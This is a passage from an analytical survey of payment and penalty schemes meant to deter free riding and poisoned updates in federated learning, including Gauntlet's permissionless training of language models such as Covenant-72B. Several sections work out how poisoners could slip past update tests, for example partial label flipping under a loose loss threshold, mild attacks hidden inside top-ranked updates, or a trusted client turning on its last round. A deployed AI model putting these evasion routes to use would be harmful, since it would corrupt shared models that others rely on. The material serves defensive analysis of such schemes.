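|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 55, 39, 32 | 3.63, 5.13, 6.32 | 15.1 |
| Lowest total | 95, 0, 0 | 4.19, 1.05, 1.05 | 6.3 |
| Lowest total with individual rationality | 71, 7, 0 | 3.63, 1.72, 1.28 | 6.6 |
| Equal penalties | 41, 21, 14 | 2.69, 2.69, 2.69 | 8.1 |

(The paper gives 6.23 for the third client working alone, but its formula, 2σ√c, gives 6.32.)

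Minimizing the total cost requires the client with the lowest data cost to supply all the data, which leaves it worse off than working alone. Requiring individual rationality raises the total cost only slightly, but that client still gains nothing from joining. A designer could give it a reason to join by setting equal penalties, but the total cost would be higher.

Clients must also be willing to do their assigned share. In the division that minimizes the total subject to individual rationality, the second client could reduce its penalty from 1.72 to 100/71 ≈ 1.41 by collecting nothing. Checking the first client's submission is also harder, because the server would have only seven points from other clients to compare with that client's 71.

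Where possible, the mechanism of Clinton and colleagues first moves some of the work to clients with higher costs, so that the server has enough data for comparison. It then adds noise much as Chen and colleagues' mechanism does. Honest participation is an individually rational Nash equilibrium, and the total penalty is at most √n times the lowest total that individual rationality allows. This factor falls to 8 if, for each quantity the clients want to estimate, the planned division of work leaves every client no worse off than working alone. In the worst case, no equilibrium of any mechanism avoids a loss proportional to √n.

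Even the factor of 8 is a weak guarantee for small groups. When all n clients have the same cost c and estimate one quantity, this guarantee limits each client's penalty to 16σ√c/√n, which is lower than the 2σ√c of working alone only when n exceeds 64.

These guarantees assume that the other clients follow their instructions. Clinton and colleagues prove that if a mechanism is individually rational whatever the others do, every client's penalty is at least half its solo penalty. Since the others might send nothing useful, each client has to collect as much data as it would alone, and collecting that data accounts for half of its solo penalty. The same limit applies to any mechanism that makes honesty a dominant strategy. In the example with 100 clients, each would have a penalty of at least 1, compared with about 0.39 under Chen and colleagues' mechanism.

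This limit applies to mechanisms without money, where a client's only reward is what it learns from the others' data. A server that pays from its own funds and tests updates on its own data can promise an honest client a payoff that doesn't depend on what the others send.

### A fixed budget for a whole training run

If a server pays clients in money from a limited budget, making participation individually rational for everyone could shorten training. In the earlier example with 100 clients, a budget of 40,000 covers about 94 rounds if the unusual clients leave, but only 45 if the server raises the reward to 10 to keep them.

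*OPTION* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies individual rationality under such a budget when clients send updates at different times. The server charges a fee for downloading the current model and pays a reward for uploading an update. The fee is meant to be at least as high as the estimated cost of an update, so that a free rider can't obtain the model more cheaply than a client that contributes. Total rewards minus total fees must stay within a budget fixed for the whole run, so larger rewards in early rounds leave less for later ones.

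Their definition of individual rationality requires a payoff of at least 0 in every round, but their algorithm allows temporary violations. It keeps a running shortfall for each client,

new shortfall = max(0, old shortfall − payoff in this round).

If a client's payoffs in three rounds are −3, 1 and 2, its shortfall goes from 3 to 2 to 0. The server keeps a similar tally of spending above the average budget per round, and sets prices by weighing improvements in the model against growth in these tallies. A client whose shortfall ends at zero has not lost money overall, but it may have lost money in some rounds. If it is free to leave, it will stay through those rounds only if it trusts the server to make up the loss.

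Pan and colleagues simulated 80 clients with a budget of 40,000, or 200 per round. After training, the clients' shortfall was zero. In one setting the budget tally had not fully settled by the last round, but it was below 5, compared with at least 20 for the rival mechanisms. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the shared model reached 85.3% accuracy, compared with 81.1% for the best earlier mechanism they tested.

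The result on individual rationality is hard to interpret because the paper's formula for a client's payoff adds the transmission cost instead of subtracting it. This may be a misprint, but if the simulation used the same formula, a shortfall of zero doesn't show that clients covered their costs. The experiments also concern only free riders, so they don't show whether these prices would deter a client that pays the fee and uploads a poisoned update.

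## How large rewards and penalties must be

The examples so far took the reward and the deposit as given, but a server has to choose them. The right size depends on how well its test separates honest from poisoned updates and on how much an attacker stands to gain. For a pass-or-fail test, two inequalities give the smallest payments that work. They are derived here directly from expected payoffs like those in the earlier examples, not taken from the cited papers.

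### The deterrence and participation conditions

A client that puts up a deposit D gets it back with the reward R if its update passes, and loses it otherwise. Honest work costs c_h and poisoned work costs c_p, while q_h, q_p and the outside gain G have the same meaning as before. Assume for now that the attacker gets G whether or not its update passes, as it would if the server used updates at once and tested them afterwards. The expected payoffs are

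honest: q_h R − (1 − q_h)D − c_h

poisoned: q_p R − (1 − q_p)D − c_p + G.

The honest client expects (q_h − q_p)R more in rewards. It also expects to lose less of its deposit, by (1 − q_p)D − (1 − q_h)D = (q_h − q_p)D. Honest work therefore pays at least as much as poisoning when

(q_h − q_p)(R + D) ≥ G + (c_h − c_p).

This is the deterrence condition. It depends on the reward R and the deposit D only through their sum S = R + D, which is how much better off the client is if it passes than if it fails, so losing a unit of reward deters exactly as much as losing a unit of deposit.

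If staying out is worth 0, individual rationality also requires that

q_h R − (1 − q_h)D ≥ c_h.

Replacing D with S − R turns the left side into R − (1 − q_h)S, so the participation condition becomes

R ≥ c_h + (1 − q_h)S.

The reward must cover the cost of training, c_h, plus the client's expected loss from failing by chance. If staying out has value for the client, as it does for a hospital that could train its own model, c_h must include that value too.

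The deterrence condition determines S, and the participation condition determines how much of S must be reward. Suppose G = 20, both kinds of work cost 2, and honest updates pass 95% of the time. The table gives the smallest payments, with and without a deposit, for a test that catches most poisoned updates and for one that misses most.

| q_p | S | R | D | Honest client's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
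| 0.10, with deposit | 23.5 | 3.2 | 20.4 | 0 |
| 0.10, no deposit | 23.5 | 23.5 | 0 | 20.4 |
| 0.90, with deposit | 400 | 22 | 378 | 0 |
| 0.90, no deposit | 400 | 400 | 0 | 378 |

With the better test, S is 20/0.85 = 23.5. A deposit lets the server meet the deterrence condition with a reward of only 3.2. Without a deposit, the reward must be the full 23.5, and each honest client makes a profit of 20.4 per round. For 100 honest clients, the server's expected net payment rises from 200 to about 2,235. With the weaker test, the gap between the pass probabilities shrinks from 0.85 to 0.05, so S grows seventeenfold.

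Large rewards have another drawback. With R = 23.5 and no deposit, a poisoner still expects 0.10 × 23.5 − 2 + 20 = 20.4. Poisoning is unattractive only because honest training would earn the same amount. A saboteur with no usable data can't train honestly, so it compares 20.4 with the 0 it would get by staying out, and it attacks. Keeping such an attacker out requires

(1 − q_p)D ≥ q_p R + G − c_p,

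which no server can satisfy without a deposit if G is greater than c_p. The deposit of 20.4 in the table just satisfies it.

An attacker can also choose among attacks, and milder ones usually pass more often. Suppose a drastic attack brings a gain of 20 and passes 10% of the time, a milder one brings 5 and passes 80% of the time, and a barely noticeable one brings 1 and passes 94% of the time. If all three cost the same as honest work, deterring them takes an S of 23.5, 33.3 and 100 respectively. The least harmful attack requires the largest payments because it passes almost as often as honest work. If the server set S only high enough to deter the drastic attack, clients would gain more from either of the other two than from training honestly.

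### Severity, probability and random audits

Economists have long studied the same problem in crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time on something else. For a client deciding whether to poison, the alternative is honest training or staying out. A failed test corresponds to a conviction, so the server convicts poisoners with probability 1 − q_p and honest clients with probability 1 − q_h, a difference of q_h − q_p.

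Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, notes that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it reduces what they gain by staying innocent. A stricter test can therefore weaken deterrence by rejecting more honest updates. If the server in the example tightens its test so that only 2% of poisoned updates and 80% of honest updates pass, the gap between the two pass rates falls from 0.85 to 0.78. S rises from 23.5 to 25.6, and the reward needed to keep honest clients rises from 3.2 to 7.1.

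Testing every update may be expensive, so the server might audit a random sample and pay for all the updates it doesn't audit. Stigler's first approximation is that a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters as much as a certain fine of $100. If the server audits a fraction v of updates, an honest update earns the reward with probability 1 − v(1 − q_h) and a poisoned one with probability 1 − v(1 − q_p). The gap between them is v(q_h − q_p), so the deterrence condition becomes

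S ≥ (G + c_h − c_p) / (v(q_h − q_p)).

Auditing one update in ten raises S tenfold, from 23.5 to 235. The smallest reward stays at 3.2, because an honest client fails a tenth as often but loses ten times as much when it does. The whole increase in S therefore comes from the deposit, which rises from 20.4 to 232. Without a deposit, each honest client would profit by 232 per round.

Becker concludes from this arithmetic that if offenders care only about the expected punishment, the authorities can save money by catching fewer of them and raising fines in proportion, until the probability of conviction is almost zero. A server that followed this advice would audit very few updates and demand very large deposits.

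But deposits cost clients money, which the server has to make up in the reward. Suppose a test costs the server 1, and tying up a deposit for a round costs a client 0.1% of the amount. Testing every update then costs the server about 1.02 per client per round, and testing one in ten costs 0.33. Testing one in a hundred costs 2.36, more than testing everything, because the required deposit grows to about 2,350. With these figures, the cheapest option is to test about 15% of updates.

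Attitudes to risk also matter. Becker reports that the number of serious crimes in the United States generally responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of punishment, which in his model implies that offenders like risk. If poisoners also like risk, a tenfold penalty on one update in ten deters them less than the original penalty on every update. Honest clients may instead dislike risk. With forgone rewards counted in both cases, a 0.5% chance of losing 232 has about the same expected cost as a 5% chance of losing 20.4, but a cautious hospital would probably want extra payment to accept the smaller chance of the larger loss.

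### Keeping rejected updates out of the model

These figures hold G fixed at 20, which assumes that a poisoned update does its damage even when the server catches it. Most servers that test updates before averaging them also discard the ones that fail. Let B be the attacker's benefit if its update enters the model. The outside gain is then B multiplied by the probability that the update enters the model.

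If B = 20 and every update faces a test that 10% of poisoned ones pass, G falls to 2 and S to 2.4, so a reward of about 2.1 and a deposit of about 0.24 are enough. The test removes most of the attack's value, and the payments only have to offset the rest.

Random audits lose much of this benefit. If the server audits one update in ten and discards any that fail, a poisoned update still enters the model with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. G is 18.2 and S is 214, 9% less than without a filter. Moving from full testing to one audit in ten therefore raises S about ninetyfold, rather than tenfold, in a system that discards rejected updates. A server might do better to run a cheap test on every update and an expensive test on a sample.

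Discarding failures also does little against attacks that usually pass. At q_p = 0.90, G falls only from 20 to 18, and S from 400 to 360.

### What a client can afford to lose

A deposit of 378 or 2,350 may be more than a client has. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) model fines that can't exceed the offender's wealth, so a fine deters too little when the harm is greater than that wealth. Economists call this restriction limited liability.

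In federated learning, the server can make up for a smaller deposit with a larger reward, but each unit missing from the deposit adds a unit to the profit it pays every honest client in every round. Suppose clients in the original example, with G = 20 and q_p = 0.10, can deposit at most 5. S still has to be 23.5, so R has to be 18.5, and each honest client makes a profit of 15.4. If the server can't afford a reward above 10, S is at most 15 and the payments deter only attackers whose outside gain is 12.75 or less. The server still can't count on deterring attackers whose G is very large or unknown.

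A server with both hospitals and phone owners among its clients might want a larger deposit from those who can afford it. It can't let clients choose their deposits, even if every option has the same S. An honest client's expected payoff is R − (1 − q_h)S − c_h, which rises with R, so a rich hospital would choose the option with the largest reward and the smallest deposit. The server would therefore need independent evidence of what each client can pay.

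Limited liability also makes it harder to discourage the worst attacks. Stigler observes that if a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, he might as well take $5,000. Similarly, if the server takes a client's entire deposit for any failed update, a client that has decided to poison has no reason to limit the damage, except that a milder attack is more likely to pass. Charging less for mild attacks would give it another reason, but when the largest possible charge is already too small, the lower charge makes mild attacks more attractive than honest work.

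### When no penalty is large enough

If poisoned updates pass as often as honest ones, the left side of the deterrence condition is zero for any S. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, derive a more general version of this limit. They study clients that improve the score the server sees while making the model worse for its users. Each action has a value V to the client before penalties and an exposure E, the expected rate at which the server detects violations. With a penalty weight K, the client's payoff is V − K·E. (The paper writes α for the weight and D for the exposure.) If a harmful action g has a higher exposure than an honest alternative h, the client gains nothing by choosing g over h when

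K ≥ (V(g) − V(h)) / (E(g) − E(h)).

If the two exposures are equal and the harmful action has the higher value, no finite penalty can make the harmful action the worse choice. The pass-or-fail rule is a special case. Suppose every client receives R at the start and loses S if its update fails. Then E is the probability of failing, K is S, and the inequality becomes the deterrence condition.

A poor test can even favour the harmful action. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, 30 clients trained a classifier of clothing images. In one version, 30% of them dropped five of the ten kinds of clothing from their training data and fitted their updates to the server's public test images, which covered the other five. Accuracy on the public images rose from 86.8% to 97.2%, while accuracy on the dropped kinds fell from 89.8% to 86.2%. The clients weren't paid, but a server that judged updates by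 the public images would probably pass the harmful ones more often than the honest ones. Raising S would then make the harmful behaviour more profitable.

Kim and colleagues conclude that some finite penalty is enough if every harmful action has a higher exposure than some acceptable alternative. This is correct when a client has a finite number of possible actions, but it can fail when an attacker can vary the strength of its attack continuously. Suppose an attack of strength z, from 0 for honest work to 1 for a full attack, gains the attacker 20z and raises its probability of failing the test by 0.85z². Every attack then has a higher exposure than honest work, but a weak attack is only slightly more likely to fail. With a penalty of S, the attacker's advantage over honest work is 20z − 0.85z²S, which is positive for any z between 0 and 23.5/S. Its best choice is an attack at about 12% of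 full strength when S = 100, and about 1.2% when S = 1,000. Larger penalties make the attack weaker but never make honesty the best choice. A server might accept this if the remaining damage is negligible.

The paper also defines an upper threshold, above which penalties discourage useful cooperation among clients, and claims that this threshold is never below the penalty needed to stop harmful behaviour. The proof doesn't establish this, and a simple example contradicts it. Suppose two hospitals could each gain 1 by agreeing on a better way to label a rare disease, but their updates would then look unusual and fail 50 percentage points more often. They would stop cooperating if the penalty exceeded 2, but stopping the full attack above takes a penalty of 23.5, so no penalty can deter the attack and preserve the cooperation. The same conflict arises for honest clients with unusual data.

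Kim and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 30% of clients gamed the score. They measured the price of gaming, which is the share of the achievable benefit to users that gaming destroys. Raising the penalty from 0.3 to 1.5 reduced this share only from 66.8% to 64.3% and hardly changed participation. They take this as a sign that the penalty was moving towards the level needed for deterrence. But the simulation can't show where deterrence begins, because the clients' strategies were fixed and those that gamed the score could not switch to honest work however large the penalty.

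### Enforcing the payments

Both conditions assume that the server pays what it owes. If an honest client in the first example expects the server to keep its reward and deposit in 5% of the cases where its update passes, its expected payoff falls from 0 to −1.1, and it stays out. A larger deposit makes the problem worse because the server can then steal more.

*SettleFL* (Liang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a smart contract, a program on a public blockchain that makes payments according to fixed rules. In the cheaper of two versions, the server publishes a short cryptographic digest of the reward table after each round, and clients can check it against the data the server sends them. Anyone who finds an inconsistency can challenge the digest, and the server must answer with a cryptographic proof before a deadline. The server loses money to the challenger if it can't provide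 the proof; otherwise, the challenger forfeits a bond to the server. The other version attaches a proof to every digest, so it needs no challenges. On a test network for the Ethereum blockchain, with 800 clients and 50 rounds, the fees were equivalent to about $4.00 with challenges and $5.54 with a proof for every digest.

The bond deters false challenges well. In the paper's numerical example, a client earns a reward of 2, a challenge costs 1 in fees, and the bond is 2. A false challenge leaves the client with −1, compared with 2 if it does nothing. The bond can be small because an honest server can always answer a challenge with a valid proof, so a false challenge has practically no chance of succeeding. However, the analysis leaves out gains from outside the contract. Each challenge restarts the waiting period before the contract pays out, so a client who would gain more than 3 from the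 delay would still make a false challenge.

The incentive to check the server is weaker than Liang and colleagues claim. They define incentive compatibility as a Nash equilibrium and compare three strategies for a client: checking honestly, making a false challenge, and not checking. They find that checking beats not checking if the penalty on a dishonest server exceeds the fee for a challenge. In their example, the penalty is 3 and the fee is 1, so an honest client gets 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 and a client that doesn't check gets 2.

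The 3 is a bounty for catching a dishonest server, but the calculation assumes that the server is honest. In that case, a client that checks receives only its reward of 2, minus the cost of checking. If checking costs anything, the client does better by not checking, so honest behaviour by everyone isn't an equilibrium. If checking costs 0.1 and the client would win the whole bounty, a successful challenge brings 3 − 1 = 2, so checking is worthwhile only if the client thinks the server is at least 5% likely to have cheated.

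The server may be tempted to cheat if clients don't check. In the example, an honest server gets a payoff of 13, and one that tampers without being caught gets 9 because it loses a bonus of 4. But these payoffs don't count the rewards that the server withholds from clients. If it could keep more than 4 by tampering, and expected nobody to check, it would do better to cheat. The version that attaches a proof to every digest doesn't depend on clients' willingness to check.

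Neither version deters poisoned updates. Liang and colleagues leave the evaluation of updates outside their design and treat the resulting rewards as an input. Their threat model includes clients that submit incorrect updates, but none of the three client strategies involves sending one, so the equilibrium result doesn't compare honest training with poisoning. The cryptographic proof shows only that the server signed the new reward table and left the entries for earlier rounds unchanged. Because it doesn't check the rewards against the quality of anyone's work, the contract pays for any poisoned update that passes the server's test.

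Adding client deposits to such a contract would make the rewards and penalties in the two conditions more credible and could stop an attacker from withdrawing its money before a late penalty arrives. The test would still determine q_h and q_p. The server would also need a reason to apply the test fairly, because a server that keeps forfeited deposits gains 23.5 in the first example each time it fails an honest update. Sending forfeited deposits to a third party would reduce that gain to the 3.2 the server saves by not paying the reward.

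## Paying for updates that do well on the server's own test data

A server that holds clean data can test each update directly and pay according to the result. Commey and colleagues' mechanism pays a fixed reward for every update that meets a set standard. Gauntlet, a system that has run on a public blockchain, pays for the improvement an update brings.

### A fixed reward below a threshold

In Commey and colleagues' design, the server keeps 200 correctly labelled images private and computes each update's loss on them. The loss is a number that rises as a model's predictions get worse. The paper doesn't name its loss function, so the calculations below assume cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifying images. If a model gives an image's correct label a probability p, its loss on that image is −ln p, and the server averages this over all 200 images. A model that always gives the correct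 label a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.11, and one that always gives it 1% has a loss of 4.6.

The server pays R = 10 for every update with a loss below 2.5 and nothing for the rest. It then averages the updates that passed, with equal weight, or keeps the current model if none did. Training costs a client 2, and there is no deposit. The test takes little compute because the server only has to run each model on 200 images.

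Each round is formally a Bayesian game because the server knows only the share of malicious clients, but neither the payment rule nor the proofs use that share. The server judges each update separately, so this mechanism avoids the dishonest equilibria that can arise when a server pays clients for agreeing with one another.

### The two theorems

The first theorem concerns individual rationality. An honest client's expected payoff, q_h R − c, is positive exactly when

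R > c / q_h.

Commey and colleagues argue that honest training lowers the loss, so q_h is close to 1 and a reward of 10 easily covers a cost of 2. Their experiment supports this. Honest clients earned between 7.56 and 7.79 per round on average, which implies that 95.6% to 97.9% of their updates passed. A reward of 2.1 would have made joining worthwhile for the average honest client.

Honest clients' average payoff rose quickly to nearly 8, so most of the failures probably came in the first few rounds. But an average could hide a few clients with unusual data who fail every time.

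The second theorem concerns incentive compatibility, although, as noted earlier, it shows only that poisoning pays less than staying out. The proof takes q_p to be about 0, because flipped labels raise the loss on correctly labelled images. The exact condition is

q_p < c / R = 0.2.

A poisoned update that passes more than 20% of the time makes a profit from the payments alone. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the attack significantly increases the loss on the server's data. It therefore applies only to attacks the test already catches, and not to backdoors, which leave predictions on ordinary images almost unchanged.

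Lowering the reward to 2.1 would raise the break-even pass rate from 20% to 95%, so hardly any poisoner would gain by taking part. But honest clients would then earn almost nothing, and the most a client could lose by switching from honest work to poisoning would fall from about 10 to about 2. Requiring a deposit would avoid this trade-off.

The attacker's utility in this model has no outside gain. If an attacker draws a benefit B from each poisoned update that enters the model, it expects

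q_p (R + B) − c.

If the damage is worth B = 20 to an attacker, attacking is better than staying out when the chance of success, q_p, exceeds 2/30, or 6.7%. Attacking is better than honest work, which was worth at most 7.79 in the experiment, when q_p exceeds 33%. If the damage is worth 200, attacking is better than staying out even if only one attempt in a hundred succeeds.

### What a threshold of 2.5 lets through

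A loss of 2.5 corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 8%. A model that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10% has a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.30, so it passes. A client can make such a model without training by setting every parameter to zero, which gives every class the same score. The client would earn 10 per round, compared with at most 8 for honest work.

A client that returns the current model unchanged also earns 10, probably from the first round. An untrained network usually gives all classes similar probabilities, so its loss is close to 2.30. If all 100 clients returned it, the average would be the same untrained network, which would pass again in the next round. After 40 rounds, the server would have paid 40,000 without improving the model.

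Some poisoned updates pass as well. A client that flips every label trains the model to give the correct label almost no probability, which produces a high loss. Suppose the client instead flips a random 85% of the labels. A model that learned these proportions exactly would give the flipped label 85% and the correct one 15%. It would misclassify every image, yet its loss would be only −ln 0.15 = 1.90. The client would earn as much as an honest one, so any outside gain would make poisoning the better choice. Commey and colleagues did not test this attack, and a real network would match the proportions only roughly, but 1.90 is well below 2.5.

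The threshold must be much stricter, below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, to limit the damage. A model can misclassify every image with a loss barely above 0.69 by giving the correct label just under half the probability and a wrong label just over half. Each misclassified image adds at least 0.69 to the total loss, so a model with an average loss under 0.35 gets at most about half the images wrong.

Honest clients would often fail such a test in early rounds, when the shared model is still poor, and on harder tasks they might fail it later too. As future work, Commey and colleagues suggest thresholds that adapt during training. As of January 2026, the only listed version of their paper was the original from 16 July 2025.

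### An experiment with attackers who ignore their losses

Commey and colleagues compared their mechanism with plain averaging and with Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. They ran the experiment once with handwritten digits and once with images of clothing, using 100 clients and 40 rounds each time. Each client held a different mix of the ten classes and went through its data three times per round. Between 30% and 50% of clients were attackers, who shifted every label by one class.

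| Images | Attackers | Plain averaging | Krum | Payment mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30% | 95.3% | 85.3% | 97.0% |
| Digits | 40% | 87.1% | 87.2% | 97.0% |
| Digits | 50% | 43.5% | 81.6% | 96.7% |
| Clothing | 30% | 80.7% | 73.7% | 81.9% |
| Clothing | 40% | 78.6% | 69.0% | 80.3% |
| Clothing | 50% | 35.4% | 0.3% | 80.7% |

With 30% attackers, the mechanism's accuracy is less than two points above that of plain averaging. The gap is large at 50%, where half of the clients train the model on correct labels and the other half on shifted ones. The mechanism is about as accurate with 50% attackers as with 30%, so its test must have removed nearly all of the poisoned updates.

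These results show that the filter works against this attack, but they don't test whether the payments deter it. The simulated attackers flip labels in every round whatever they earn, even if their updates always fail and they lose 80 over the run. Every accuracy in the table would have been the same if the server had paid nobody. A test of deterrence would let clients choose each action based on their earnings, then count how many still poisoned. If clients could also return the current model, they would probably learn that this pays better than training.

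The mechanism also has an advantage in the comparison because neither plain averaging nor Krum has access to the 200 clean images. FLTrust, an earlier defence, is more comparable. Its server trains an update on a small clean dataset and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction. Commey and colleagues discuss FLTrust but don't include it in the experiment. They say their method does not rely on trusted data, although the private test images are trusted data.

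Two of the paper's numbers don't match its results. The abstract reports that the mechanism beats plain averaging by 51.7 points on digits with 50% attackers, but the accuracies differ by 53.2 points. The 51.7 figure seems to be the drop in plain averaging's accuracy as attackers increase from 30% to 50%, which is 51.75 points.

The other error matters more for the cost of the scheme. The paper reports "total revenue" of 31,200 with 50% attackers on digits and treats this as the server's spending, but fifty honest clients paid 10 in each of 40 rounds could receive at most 20,000. The reported figure equals the honest clients' average profit of 7.79 multiplied by 100 clients and 40 rounds. It therefore appears to count the attackers as honest and to subtract the clients' training costs, which don't reduce the server's spending. The same formula reproduces the other five revenue figures to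 within rounding. If no poisoned update passed, the server spent about 27,000 with 30% attackers and 19,600 with 50%, so spending would fall as attackers replaced honest clients, instead of staying stable as the paper claims.

### Paying for the fall in loss

Under a fixed threshold, a client is paid for the quality of the whole model it returns, though most of that quality may come from the model the server sent at the start of the round. Gauntlet pays for the difference the client makes. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) presents Gauntlet as a mechanism for large language models. Anyone can join without approval and earn crypto tokens through Bittensor, a blockchain network of "subnets" with separate tasks and reward schemes.

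Participants send updates much as clients do in federated learning, and a "validator" acts as the server. Because the training data are public text instead of private records, the validator can choose which text each client should train on and test that client's update on the same text, which a server in ordinary federated learning cannot do.

For each client it evaluates, the validator measures the current model's loss on a random sample of text, applies the client's update on its own, and measures the loss again:

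score = loss before − loss after.

If the loss falls from 3.000 to 2.996, the score is 0.004. An unchanged copy of the current model scores zero, and a harmful update usually gets a negative score. The validator applies each update with a smaller step than it uses in training, because a single client's update is noisier than an average of many. Lidin and colleagues found that with larger steps, even useful updates could score below zero and the ranking of clients became inconsistent.

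Scores from different rounds are hard to compare because a client doing the same thing can get very different results even in consecutive rounds. In the live run, the validator also had time to evaluate only five clients per round. Gauntlet therefore ranks those five against each other and feeds the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games that estimates each client's relative strength from occasional comparisons.

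A client could still get a good score without training by copying someone else's update, since all updates are visible to other participants. To discourage this, the validator assigns each client some text and compares the fall in loss on that text with the fall on random text. Let a be +1 if the update helps more on the assigned text and −1 if it doesn't. The validator keeps a running average m of these results,

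new m = γ × old m + (1 − γ) × a,

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes. If a client's update helps more on its own text 90% of the time, its m settles around 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A copied update has no special connection with the copier's text, so it should do better there about half the time, and m stays near zero.

The validator runs cheaper checks on a larger number of clients. An update must arrive within a short time window and have the right format. Each client also sends a few of its model's parameters, which show roughly how many training steps its copy of the model differs from the validator's. A client that is more than three steps out, or fails another check, has its m multiplied by 0.75. After five failures, m is down to 24% of its original value. (The penalty works backwards for a client whose m is already negative, because it moves m closer to zero.)

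A client's final score is its rating multiplied by m. To divide the payments, the validator subtracts the lowest final score from everyone's and squares the result:

share of payments = (own score − lowest score)² / sum of these squares over all clients.

Because of the squaring, clients earn more by concentrating their computing power in one strong account than by spreading it over several weak ones. The top 15 clients' updates are also averaged into the model with equal weight, and the validator ignores the others.

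### A live run without a proof

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. For comparison, they trained a model of the same kind conventionally, with 15 machines that each processed 400,000 words or word fragments per round. The two models did about equally well on three standard tests. On HellaSwag, where a model must pick the most sensible continuation of a passage, both scored 51.0%.

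The Gauntlet model learned faster per round in the first half of the run. Lidin and colleagues suggest that payment led clients to process more data than the standard script specified, or to adjust their training settings to reduce the loss faster. They couldn't measure how much data each client used, so they estimate the total at 100 to 200 billion word fragments, compared with 120 billion for the conventional model. The Gauntlet run may therefore have needed considerably more computation for the same result.

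They also simulated three clients. One used the standard amount of data, one used twice as much, and one fell three rounds behind and carried on with an outdated model. The ratings soon ranked them in the right order. None of the three sent a poisoned or copied update, so the simulation shows that the rating responds to effort and synchronisation but doesn't test how well the rating handles attacks.

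The paper has no theorem on incentive compatibility or individual rationality, and parts of the payment formula make either one hard to prove. The lowest-scoring client always gets a share of zero, even if everyone trains honestly, so a client that expects to come last has no reason to join. Weak clients can also lose money without coming last. If three clients score 3, 1 and 0 and share a payment of 100, they receive 90, 10 and 0. If training costs each of them 15, only the first makes a profit. Lidin and colleagues want strong competition, so they may accept losing the other two.

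The same subtraction can reward copying. If three clients score 20, 0 and −5, the client that scores 0 still receives 3.8% of the payments. A copier with that score has no training costs, so it can keep its whole share as profit.

Ranking gives poisoners a different opportunity. Suppose the validator evaluates five clients whose updates lower the loss by 0.0040, 0.0021, 0.0020, 0.0019 and 0.0018. The first client could add a harmful change that makes the model worse on one topic and reduces its own score to 0.0022. It would still come first, and its rating would be the same. As long as the update still helped more on its assigned text, the client would lose no money, so even a tiny outside gain would make the harmful update more attractive than the honest one. The most productive clients can give up the most score without losing rank.

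Commey and colleagues' threshold has a similar weakness, because an update with a loss of 2.4 earns as much as one with a loss of 0.1. Paying clients in proportion to the fall in loss would lower their pay for any measured harm. But payments would then also vary with the large swings in scores that led Lidin and colleagues to use rankings.

Neither paper proves that honest training is a best response for a client that can also copy, mix some harm into a useful update, or benefit from damage to the model.

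### When a trusted client turns

Gauntlet's filter is slower than Commey and colleagues', which rejects a failing update in the same round. With 25 clients and five evaluations per round, the validator would evaluate each client once every five rounds on average. Even when it evaluates a poisoned update, the choice of the top 15 clients depends on ratings built up over many rounds, so a client with a long good record would probably keep its place for at least that round, and its update would enter the model.

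Lidin and colleagues recognise this risk. They give the example of a client that sends one enormous update, which could disrupt the model before the client's score has time to fall. To guard against this, the system rescales all updates to the same size before averaging them. It then uses only the direction of the average change in each parameter, so every parameter moves by the same fixed step. Lidin and colleagues report that rescaling greatly reduced the effect of faulty or malicious clients, but they give no figures.

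Payments discourage such an attack only through lost future income. A client that earns a profit of 3 per round and would need 20 rounds to rebuild its rating risks losing 60 by sending a bad update, much as if it had put up a deposit of that size. Payments don't deter a client that is about to leave, because it has no future income to lose.

### Covenant-72B

In the largest test of Gauntlet so far, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion words and word fragments (*Covenant-72B*, March 2026). Each client needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, which made honest participation expensive and probably kept out casual attackers.

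The validator ran the fast checks on every client and could include up to 20 updates per round. As in the earlier run, it tested whether updates helped more on a client's assigned text than on random text, but different clients' assignments could now overlap. It also scaled updates relative to the median update size so that an unusually large one wouldn't dominate the average.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions. LLaMA-2-70B, a model of similar size that Meta trained in its own data centres on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, Covenant-72B scored lower than LLaMA-2-70B, with 80.6% against 84.3%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was somewhat old-fashioned by 2026 (Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*). Still, the result shows that training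 open to contributions from strangers can produce a useful model.

During the run, an average of 24.4 clients submitted updates in each round and the validator used 16.9 of them, leaving out about 31%. The validator could use up to 20 per round, so the limit can't explain all of the exclusions unless participation varied a great deal between rounds. Lidin and colleagues attribute the exclusions to failed checks and low-quality updates, and mention clients suspected of copying.

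However, they don't say how many updates fell into each category or whether any were deliberate attacks. A saboteur and an honest client with a slow internet connection would both count as excluded. The model's good results could mean that Gauntlet stopped serious attacks, that payments discouraged them, or that nobody attempted any. A run in which researchers secretly submitted some poisoned updates would help distinguish these explanations.

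Participation gives better evidence about individual rationality. At least 70 different accounts contributed during the run, and new clients usually replaced those that left. Presumably most of them expected to earn more than their computing costs. But the figures don't show how many honest clients decided the payments were too low, and training had to be extended because fewer clients took part than planned.

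### The payments after the run

Covenant AI, the company behind the model, left Bittensor on 9 April 2026. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling a supposedly decentralised system and of suspending token payments to the company's subnets, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Steeves denied this the next day and said he had no power to suspend the payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). Both men helped write the original Gauntlet paper.

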